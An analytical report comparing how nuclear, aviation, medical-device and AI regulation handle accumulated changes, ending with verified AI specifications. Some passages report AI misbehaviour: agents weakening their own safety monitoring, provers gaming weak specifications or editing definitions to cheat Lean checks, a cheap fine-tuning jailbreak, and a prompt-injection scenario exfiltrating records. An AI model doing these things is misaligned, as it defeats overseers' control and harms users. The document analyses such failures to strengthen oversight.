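When the NRC rewrote section 50.59 in 1999, it refused to let companies use the guide's thresholds to approve their own changes. The guide was for changes that NRC staff would review, and the NRC thought that using risk assessment under section 50.59 would need a more fundamental revision of the rule. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would make such a revision. A company could use a risk assessment to show that a change would increase the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction no more than minimally, though the other six criteria would still apply. The company could do this only if the NRC had accepted its risk model in an earlier application and the change preserved safety margins and defence in depth, the principle of having several independent protections.

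*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (ACRS, 2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman from its advisory committee, gives the numerical limits. In the same units, each change would have to add less than 0.5 to the core damage frequency, and the cumulative figure would have to stay below 100. This would give the first two criteria the fixed numerical limit they now lack, but the limit would be loose for a fairly safe plant. The plant in the example could make almost 200 changes that each add 0.4, and become five times as risky, before reaching it.

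The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the new route but noted that the draft guidance gave little help in judging whether margins and defence in depth were still adequate. NRC staff check those judgements when a company applies for approval under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under the new route, the company would make them without this check, so the committee recommended that the NRC focus on them in its early audits.

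The proposal would also loosen the criterion on methods. A company could change some of its calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved its programme for testing computer models and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC argues that modern models are often more accurate than those in old safety reports, and that having to apply for permission discourages companies from using better tools. That argument is fair for any one model, but in 1999 the NRC called control of methods essential, "especially in light of the flexibility" it was giving companies elsewhere in the rule. The new proposal would relax two of the other criteria at the same time. The advisory committee wanted staff to check the whole package for contradictions and adverse interactions between the changes, because it was so broad and so quickly written.

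Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). The proposal was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the same presidential order.

### The changed product rule in aviation

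Aircraft makers have less freedom than nuclear companies to change an approved design without the regulator's approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the change, although it often delegates the work to engineers employed by the maker. The question in aviation is how long a design can be held to the safety standards that applied when the FAA first approved it.

Under the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a changed aircraft must normally meet the standards in force when the maker applies for the change. The maker may use older standards if the change is not significant. Even for a significant change, it may use them for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or where meeting the new standard would add little to safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction,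 or invalidates the assumptions on which the FAA certified it. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, a separate rule requires a new type certificate, the approval that a new aircraft design needs.

When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones. Its advisory circular gives the example of a maker that wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 per cent, after earlier increases of 10 and 15 per cent that did not lead to an update of the standards. The FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 30 per cent. Once the maker has brought the design up to newer standards, the FAA counts later changes from that design. The baseline therefore stays fixed until someone has assessed the accumulated change, which is better than the NRC's moving baseline. This approach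 works best for quantities that engineers can add up, such as weight.

### Reviews after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled.

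The FAA had classed the 737 MAX as a significant change, so the failure did not come from a series of small steps that each stayed below the threshold. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond. The panel recommended assessing how each change affects the whole aircraft system, including its crew, and setting criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety features.

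Part of the difficulty was that the 737 MAX did not have to meet all of the current standard for alerting pilots to faults, because the FAA accepted that redesigning the 737's system would be impractical. Pilots had to deal with this exception and the new software at the same time, even though reviewers could judge them separately.

Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, the company extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The panel found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other enough, so few people could understand the revised software as a whole.

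A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary put less weight on the type of certificate, concluding in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. This is plausible, because reviewers of a new design could have accepted the same wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But the panel had mostly criticized how reviewers looked at the changes, which the committee's conclusion does not address. Congress sided with the panel in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which directed the FAA to revise the process so that it evaluates proposed changes in the context of the whole aircraft.

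### Changes to medical devices

Many medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k) clearance. The maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for a major change in what the device is for. The maker decides whether a change needs a new clearance. If it decides that the change doesn't, it puts a note in its own files and usually doesn't tell the FDA.

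Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on device changes, a manufacturer should compare each modified device with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the version currently on sale. If a manufacturer thins the wall of a catheter by 3 per cent on five occasions, the fifth review should consider a wall 14 per cent thinner than the one the FDA cleared. If a manufacturer introduces several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together.

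A good baseline is of little use if the manufacturer misjudges the change. Duodenoscopes are flexible instruments that doctors pass through the mouth to treat the bile ducts, then clean and reuse. Olympus redesigned one with a sealed channel, intended to keep contamination out, and began selling it in the United States in 2010 without a new clearance. The FDA later told the company it needed one. By then hospitals had linked outbreaks of drug-resistant infection to this model and similar ones, in which bacteria could survive cleaning in the mechanism at the tip. As at Altona, the change was partly meant to reduce a risk. The FDA might have cleared the redesign if Olympus had applied, since it had cleared other duodenoscopes that were hard to clean.

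Changes can also accumulate from one clearance to the next, because the baseline resets whenever the FDA clears a new version, and a new device may claim equivalence to a predicate that itself relied on an earlier one. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced a metal-on-metal hip implant back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Its maker had withdrawn the implant because too many were failing. The FDA had compared it with its predicates but had not required a clinical trial to show that the final combination of features was safe.

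### Predetermined change control plans

Software that learns from data is awkward for this system because its maker may want to retrain it several times a year. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

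- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, covering the data, the retraining, the performance the new version must achieve, and how users will receive it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks.

Changes made under a predetermined change control plan must keep the device within its intended use. A plan for software that looks for lung tumours on scans could cover retraining on images from more hospitals, but it could not turn the software into a tool for choosing treatment. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. If a change falls outside the plan or fails its tests, the maker must follow the ordinary rule for device changes. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

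The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans treats accumulation more thoroughly than either section 50.59 or the changed product rule. It recommends that the manufacturer compare the device with each change against the unmodified device, explain how one change affects the others, and describe the collective effect of making them all. The law also prevents changes made under a plan from forming a chain of predicates, because another manufacturer can use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally cleared.

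How well the protocol limits accumulated change depends on its pass mark. Suppose the FDA clears software that finds 92 per cent of tumours. If the protocol allows each new version's detection rate to be up to 1 percentage point lower than the last, six updates could reduce it to 86 per cent. If the protocol instead requires every version to find at least 91 per cent, the second 1-point drop would fail.

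Repeated testing on the same images also makes it more likely that a version that is too weak will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the maker tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A maker that retrains often therefore needs a supply of fresh test images and has to keep them away from the people who train the software.

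### What a chemical plant could adopt

The NRC's shrinking allowance would suit quantities that engineers at a chemical plant already calculate. In the earlier example, a relief valve could pass 100 tonnes an hour and the worst case was 80, but repeated increases of 2 per cent made the valve too small at the twelfth change. If each change could use only 10 per cent of the remaining margin without a specialist's approval, the worst case after twelve changes would be about 94 tonnes an hour. The company should also set a fixed point, such as 95, beyond which every increase needs a full study, because the calculation may be wrong by more than the remaining margin. It would need a current list of relief valves, with the capacity of each and the largest flow it might have to pass, and similar lists for pipe supports and flare systems.

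The rule on calculation methods would cost companies very little. An engineer who uses a new model to show that a valve is still big enough would need separate approval for the model, and would run it for the plant with and without the change. The company would have to keep its original calculations and their assumptions, which many older plants have lost.

A plant could adopt the practice, used in aviation and medical devices, of comparing each change with the last state that someone assessed as a whole. For most plants, that is the state at the last full hazard study. The reviewer would need the drawings from that date and a list of every change since, including temporary ones. Someone would first have to check both against the plant itself, as in a revalidation.

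Chemical companies would find it much harder to keep a running total of risk like the one in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Nuclear companies have spent decades building and checking models of whole reactors. A chemical company would need failure rates for its own equipment, an estimate of how often each accident could start, and a model that included shared power, steam and staff. Such a model might be worthwhile for a large refinery, but a small plant that makes a different product every month would probably spend more time updating it than using it.

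Predetermined plans could help with changes that a plant makes repeatedly, such as switching between crude oils. The company would approve a range of crudes in advance, along with the measurements required for each switch and the results that would end the permission. At Richmond, for example, a plan could have tied any rise in sulfur to the measured thickness of the most vulnerable pipes. The plan would have required a record of which lengths of pipe were low in silicon, and thickness readings from those lengths, not only from the fittings.

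## Existing rules on successive changes to AI systems

An AI developer can change its product in more ways than a chemical company can, and much faster. It can retrain the model, the network at the centre of the system. It can also rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to new tools, or adjust the software that monitors it, all without retraining it. As of late 2026, the duty to reassess a system after such changes comes mainly from European law and the leading developers' own policies.

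### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If another company makes such a modification, it takes over the provider's duties.

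The Act exempts systems that keep learning after sale from a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, much as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. For example, the provider of the screening software could plan to retrain it every month on new applications, within stated limits on accuracy, without a new assessment each time. The provider would need a new assessment before selling the software as a way to choose which employees to dismiss.

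The definition concerns a single change, and the Act does not require providers to add changes up. Its requirements still limit their cumulative effect, because they stay the same as the system is modified. Suppose a provider has declared that its software is right 90 per cent of the time, and the true figure is 93 per cent. If each unplanned update lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the seventh brings it to 89.5 per cent and affects compliance, although that update is no bigger than the others.

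There is little experience with the test so far. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

### Modified general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document these models, and must assess and reduce the risks of any model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by training it further (fine-tuning), becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a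 third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much the modification changes the model's safety. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on that scale takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

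The threshold also applies to "the modification", so how it applies to a series of modifications depends on whether the Commission adds them together. If training the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. Five rounds of fine-tuning at 5 × 10²⁴ each would exceed it only if added together.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations therefore comes under the law if several rounds of fine-tuning add another 2 × 10²⁵. Developers must publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a covered model, but the law sets no numerical test for substantial modification.

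### Updating a model's safety report

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code writes a Model Report for each model, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish reassessing the model's risks before releasing the change.

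The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, shows how one developer applies this. It gives three examples of such grounds: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. These conditions could serve the same purpose as a chemical plant's safe operating limits, if someone can measure them.

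Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

The first exemption compares the model with its state at the last update, so successive small improvements add up. Under the second, a changed model could keep an old report for months if the planned release is delayed. For the third, the Code lets a developer compare a model only with an earlier one that went through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the Code appeared. This prevents most chains like the one behind the metal-on-metal hip implant, in which each device relied on its resemblance to an earlier one.

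### The old triggers for accumulated change

Developers' first safety frameworks had explicit triggers for accumulated change. They used a measure called effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A developer that uses three times as much computing power, with algorithms that get three times as much out of it, has raised effective compute ninefold. The frameworks called for new tests after a certain increase, and two of them also set a time limit:

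| Framework | Increase in effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

Such a rule still applies to a series of small steps if the developer measures the increase from the last model it tested. If each of three successive versions has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the third has about 4.1 times that of the tested model, which would have required new tests at Anthropic. The time limits covered improvements that use little computing power, such as fine-tuning and better tools.

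Anthropic also wanted its tests to leave a safety buffer. A model that passed was supposed to be safe even with six times the effective compute, so that it would not become dangerous before the next test, which was due at four times.

These rules proved hard to follow. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one set of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. With its techniques, the company could not confidently predict how a larger model would behave. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

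Effective compute was also becoming a worse guide to what models could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that it was revised partly because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contain either trigger. They mention effective compute only in a footnote that explains what doubling the speed of AI progress would mean. This version (3.4) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on 2 December.

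### What triggers a new assessment now

Anthropic no longer uses the old triggers. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model.

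Comparing each new model with those already analysed should stop small changes from accumulating unnoticed. But Anthropic counts analyses in system cards, which usually accompany new models, as well as those in Risk Reports, so the baseline moves with every release if each one comes with such an analysis. "Significantly" also has no numerical threshold, so ten releases could each be slightly more capable than the last without any of them requiring a separate analysis.

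The regular report is a useful backstop. If changes are spread evenly over the six months between reports, a change waits three months on average for the next one, compared with two and a half years at a chemical plant that revalidates every five years. But a developer may release several models in six months, while few plants are rebuilt several times in five years.

OpenAI's rules depend more on whether a change could make a model dangerous. Its framework defines two levels of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create new kinds of risk. The framework applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a level whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. Examples include a new frontier model, a significant change in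 how people can use an existing one, and an incremental update with an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

The last example is awkward, because a developer usually has to test an update to find out that its capabilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI also makes an exception for models that it fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise derives from one it found to be below the High level. These ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for a single derived model, but if the company derives a second model from the first and a third from the second, it should compare the third with the model it tested.

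The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a risk assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. A later version of the same model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Like the other two triggers, this one has no numerical threshold.

All three developers set out the levels of capability that would call for stronger safeguards, and those levels don't rise with each release. They protect against accumulated change better than the triggers do, because a model that reaches a level gradually is as dangerous as one that reaches it in a single step. But they work only if the developer tests often enough to notice when a model has reached one.

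The levels and triggers can also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable, so the revision does not mean it was loosening its rules.

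Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It publishes a marked-up comparison of most new versions with the one before. This makes each revision easy to check, but someone who reads only the latest comparison will not see the changes made in earlier revisions.

### The continuous-evolution pattern

A safety case for an AI system can go out of date within weeks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a reusable argument for keeping one valid, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. It covers retraining, new data, new tools and changes to the software around the model. Its main claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and it supports this claim in three ways:

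- the developer made the update through a formal change-control procedure, and can reverse it
- on safety tests, the new version is not significantly worse, in the statistical sense, than the previous version or some other chosen system
- indicators of the system's safety in use stay within bounds that the developer declared beforehand.

The developer also keeps a record showing that someone rechecked and approved the updated safety case.

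The second argument can create a moving baseline, and the statistics make it worse. Suppose a developer tests each version on 1,000 harmful requests. The original fulfils 5 per cent of them, and each update raises this by 1 percentage point. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, the results are:

| Version | Harmful requests fulfilled | Significantly worse than the previous version? | Significantly worse than the original? |
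|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 6% | No | No |
| Update 2 | 7% | No | No |
| Update 3 | 8% | No | Yes |
| Update 4 | 9% | No | Yes |
| Update 5 | 10% | No | Yes |

Every update passes a comparison with the previous version, yet the fifth version fulfils twice as many harmful requests as the original. A comparison with the original would have detected the problem at the third update. If every version is tested on the same requests, the developer could use a more sensitive test that compares the answers one by one, but it would still miss a small enough decline in safety.

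This argument is also easier to make when testing is weak. With only 100 requests, even a rise from 5 to 12 per cent would not be statistically significant. A better rule would require the developer to show that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin, which is harder to show with a small test. Lee and colleagues use such a margin elsewhere, in a pattern for comparing an AI system with the people or software it replaces.

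Small declines can still add up if the margin applies to the difference between versions. The paper's worked example is an AI tool that helps to assess bids for government contracts. On 200 invented bids, a human reviewer working with the tool was inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for two human reviewers. Lee and colleagues set a limit of 5 per cent, but they describe it both as a limit on the difference between the two rates and as a limit on the rate itself. As with the tumour-detecting software, only the second kind of limit would stop small declines from adding up.

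The pattern's third argument can prevent this as long as the developer keeps the bound on an indicator fixed. The pattern does not require that, so a developer could declare a looser bound before each update. It would be safer to require the same approval for changing a bound as for changing the system.

Risk can rise even under a fixed bound if the bound limits the wrong quantity. Two versions of a system may each fulfil 5 per cent of harmful requests, but if the second is much more capable, its answers will be more useful to someone planning an attack.

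Experience with earlier versions is still reasonable evidence. Lee and colleagues give the example of inferring that an update is safe because its two predecessors ran safely for over a year and it does at least as well on their safety tests. They add that such reasoning cannot guarantee future behaviour. Similarly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that their developer did not intend. Another reason is direct tests of the models. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A long run of safe predecessors would give no warning of such a change, just as the smooth flow in the oleum pipe gave no warning that it would become turbulent.

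### Prompts, tools, monitoring and permissions

An AI system can become more dangerous even if its model does not change. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, read its customer records, and a month later another team lets the same agent send email to anyone. A hostile message could now trick the agent into emailing the records to a stranger, which neither permission alone would have allowed. Safety tests of the model alone would give the same results before and after these changes.

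OpenAI's framework lists significant new features among the changes that can require a new assessment, and the company's European commitments cover new integrations. Neither document requires a developer to consider combinations of features that are each too small to be significant.

The closest match to management of change in a chemical plant is in an appendix to the *Preparedness Framework*. For models at the High level, OpenAI requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to systems, applications and infrastructure before putting them into use. Changes to critical infrastructure need approval from more than one person, and staff must be able to reverse them. The requirement to review modifications has no minimum size, which is a strength. But it is one of the framework's security controls, so reviewers may look mainly for ways a change could help someone steal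 the model or break into the company, and pay less attention to what the model can do after the change.

Earlier templates gave more weight to the possibility that the change procedure itself could fail. In the safety-case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for autonomous vehicles and similar systems, the developer justifies a change by showing that the agreed changes are adequate, that staff implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

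Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the model's owner may update it without notice, so the company's safety case can lapse even if the company changes nothing. The company can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version, or by running its safety tests on a schedule instead of only after its own updates.

Changes to monitoring deserve the same care as changes to the model, because safety arguments increasingly depend on monitoring. If staff make a monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, the share of an agent's harmful actions that it catches might fall from 95 to 90 per cent, which would double the number it misses. There will often be pressure for such changes, since monitoring takes time and money. According to Constantin, the new monitoring for Astra added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

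Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards as its Risk Report describes them or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next report. The public may therefore learn of a change some months after it takes effect, much as American regulators learn of most changes to a nuclear plant from a summary sent every two years. Anthropic also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

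One of the risk thresholds in Anthropic's policy applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by gradually expanding an existing model's permissions. Moving a model from research into everyday use has a similar effect, because its safeguards change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in isolated environments during research but closely monitoring their behaviour once staff start using them.

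All these procedures assume that a person decides to make the change. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An AI system can therefore change its own safeguards without anyone proposing or reviewing the change. A rule that engineers must submit every change for review would not catch this, because an engineer who asks an agent to get a stalled job running may not know that the agent will alter a monitor to do it.

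The most direct protection is to deny agents the permissions needed to change their own monitoring, and to require more than one person to approve any such change. Chemical companies have to send someone round the plant to compare it with its drawings, but AI developers can have a program compare the current monitoring settings and permissions with the approved ones every few minutes. The agents must not be able to alter that program, its alarms or the record of what was approved.

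## How revisions to a verified AI specification or world model could be gated

A program that compares an AI system's settings with the approved ones can show that something has changed, but not whether the system is still safe. Some researchers hope to establish safety with a mathematical proof, which a developer could repeat after every change. Change review would still be necessary, because the proof depends on a specification and a world model that people also revise.

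### The three parts of the guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides a safety guarantee for an AI system into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. When a full proof is too hard, the verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

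The world model can be inexact, but it should err on the side of including too much, so that the proof covers everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. People are especially hard to predict, so a model can list several ways a person might behave without giving the odds of each. The verifier then has to check the system against every one.

Together, the world model and the specification serve as the equivalent of a plant's design basis, and can go out of date in the same way. For example, people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which could invalidate a safety assessment based on earlier test miles. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors to check the model's assumptions while the system runs, so that a self-driving car can switch to a backup if an assumption fails.

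They also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an *ε* of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90 per cent, so even a correct proof can leave up to about a one in ten chance of a violation.

### Versions, branches and merges

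Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), unrelated to the French accident database of the same name, funds tools for building such guarantees. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme originally planned to train specialised AI systems for this work too. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it dropped this part because general AI models were improving faster than expected, and broadened the tools instead. The programme's current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), makes cybersecurity the first application and gives the end of 2027 as the programme's expected finish.

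The programme has included version control from the start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, asked for languages in which a small change to one component would need only a small change to the proof. It also asked for ways to prove that two models behave identically, that one model's behaviour contains the other's, or that the two differ by no more than a stated amount.

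In the system Ammann describes, many AI agents work on separate copies of the models, specifications and proofs, then merge their changes. The database can reject a change without a valid proof, and it keeps abandoned attempts as a record. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people audit the specifications and assumptions, for example by showing edge cases, hidden assumptions and where each change came from.

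There is no obvious way to show a reviewer what has changed. In the online discussion *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) suspected that there might be no natural way to list the differences between two world models, or even two specifications. Owen Lynch replied that a line-by-line comparison would not necessarily mean much, and that reviewers should see which entities and laws a revision adds or deletes. Dougherty thought the harder problem was measuring how much a whole model had changed.

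These plans do not specify which revisions a person must approve or how far a series of revisions may go. The argument and gate below are new and combine change review from other industries with research on verified software. Nobody has built or tested the combination as a whole.

### What re-proving misses

Let *M* be the set of all courses of events that the world model allows with the AI system running, and let *φ* be the set that the specification permits. The verifier proves that

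*M* ⊆ *φ*,

meaning that every course of events in *M* is also in *φ*. People's safety depends on more than this. If *W* is the set of things that can really happen and *G* is the set of outcomes that are really acceptable, the whole argument is

*W* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *φ* ⊆ *G*.

The verifier checks only whether the AI system meets the specification within the world model. People have to judge whether the model includes everything that can happen and whether everything the specification permits is acceptable.

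If someone loosens the specification by replacing *φ* with a larger set, the old proof is still valid, because *M* was inside the old set and so is inside the new one. The same is true if someone removes events from *M*, because whatever remains was already inside *φ*. At the extreme, every system will pass if the specification permits everything or if nothing can happen in the model. Tightening the specification or adding events to the model can break the proof, so the verifier may reject those revisions, but it will never reject one that only loosens the specification or removes events.

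Loosening *φ* or shrinking *M* does not immediately change what the system does. The system still meets the old specification within the old model, so tests run straight after the revision will find nothing wrong. The danger comes with the next version, which only has to meet the looser specification within the smaller model. Similarly, at Flixborough, raising the pressure during start-up was harmless until someone installed the bypass.

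Suppose an AI system moves fuel between storage tanks. Its specification requires an operator to check the receiving tank before every transfer and confirm that it has room. Over a year, the site asks for three exemptions:

| Exemption | Why it looks safe by itself |
|---|---|
| Between checks, the system may make one transfer of up to 5 tonnes without a new check | Every tank has room for 5 tonnes above its normal full mark |
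| The system may enlarge a transfer in progress if the tank's gauge shows room | An operator has just checked the tank and its gauge |
| If the gauge is out of service, the system may calculate the level from its record of past transfers | An operator still looks at the tank before every transfer |

Each of the three exemptions was safe only because of a check that another one removed. With all three in force, the system can start a 5-tonne transfer that nobody has checked, enlarge it to 400 tonnes, and rely on a calculated level because the gauge is broken. If the record of past transfers is wrong, the tank overflows.

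The original specification is *φ*₀ and the later versions are *φ*₁, *φ*₂ and *φ*₃. Each version permits everything the previous one did, so the original proof covers all four. The developer then installs a faster controller that makes full use of the exemptions. The verifier correctly proves that it meets *φ*₃, although it would have failed against *φ*₀. A reviewer who compares *φ*₃ with *φ*₂ sees only a sensible rule for broken gauges, but a comparison with *φ*₀ would reveal the unchecked 400-tonne transfer.

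Removing possibilities from the world model can have the same effect. Suppose the original model allows for the gauge sticking. After 1,000 transfers without a stuck gauge, an engineer deletes that possibility as unrealistic, and a controller that relies entirely on the gauge can then pass verification. But this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the gauge stuck in three of every 1,000 transfers on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no stuck gauge in 1,000 transfers.

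### Evidence from verified software and mathematics

Programmers have been proving for decades that software meets its specification, but some of the specifications have been wrong. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes earlier work that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each bug let an incorrect program pass verification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a small manual check of AI-written programs that had passed verification. Roughly 9 per cent of their specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the originals.

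*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the answer is not negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0 and passes. In one of the paper's tests of AI-written code, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of programs, but only 1.9 per cent of the accepted ones had a proof tied to a separately defined requirement. About 95 per cent had no stated requirement for the result. The programs were not necessarily wrong. The prompts, copied from earlier work, did not ask for such requirements, and a proof can be meaningful without them. But the acceptance rate alone does not show how little the verifier had to prove.

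AI systems can also learn to exploit a weak specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model by rewarding it when its programs passed the verifier. Some specifications were so weak that a program could pass by always returning the same value, and the model drifted towards short, repetitive answers of this sort.

An AI prover that can edit the material around a theorem has another way to cheat. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. Around the 80th step of training, the success rate suddenly shot up. The automatic checks confirmed that Lean accepted the proof and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could freely edit the definitions and commands around the theorem, and it had learned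 to cheat that way. The researchers added a stricter check and resumed training from the 80th step. They then compared the two resulting models on 1,024 problems:

| Proofs that pass | Model trained with the old checks | Model trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the proof | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The stricter check also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

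The first model looked much better on the old checks but produced far fewer genuine proofs. For the fuel system, freezing the sentence "no transfer may overfill a tank" would achieve little if an agent could still edit the definition of "overfill".

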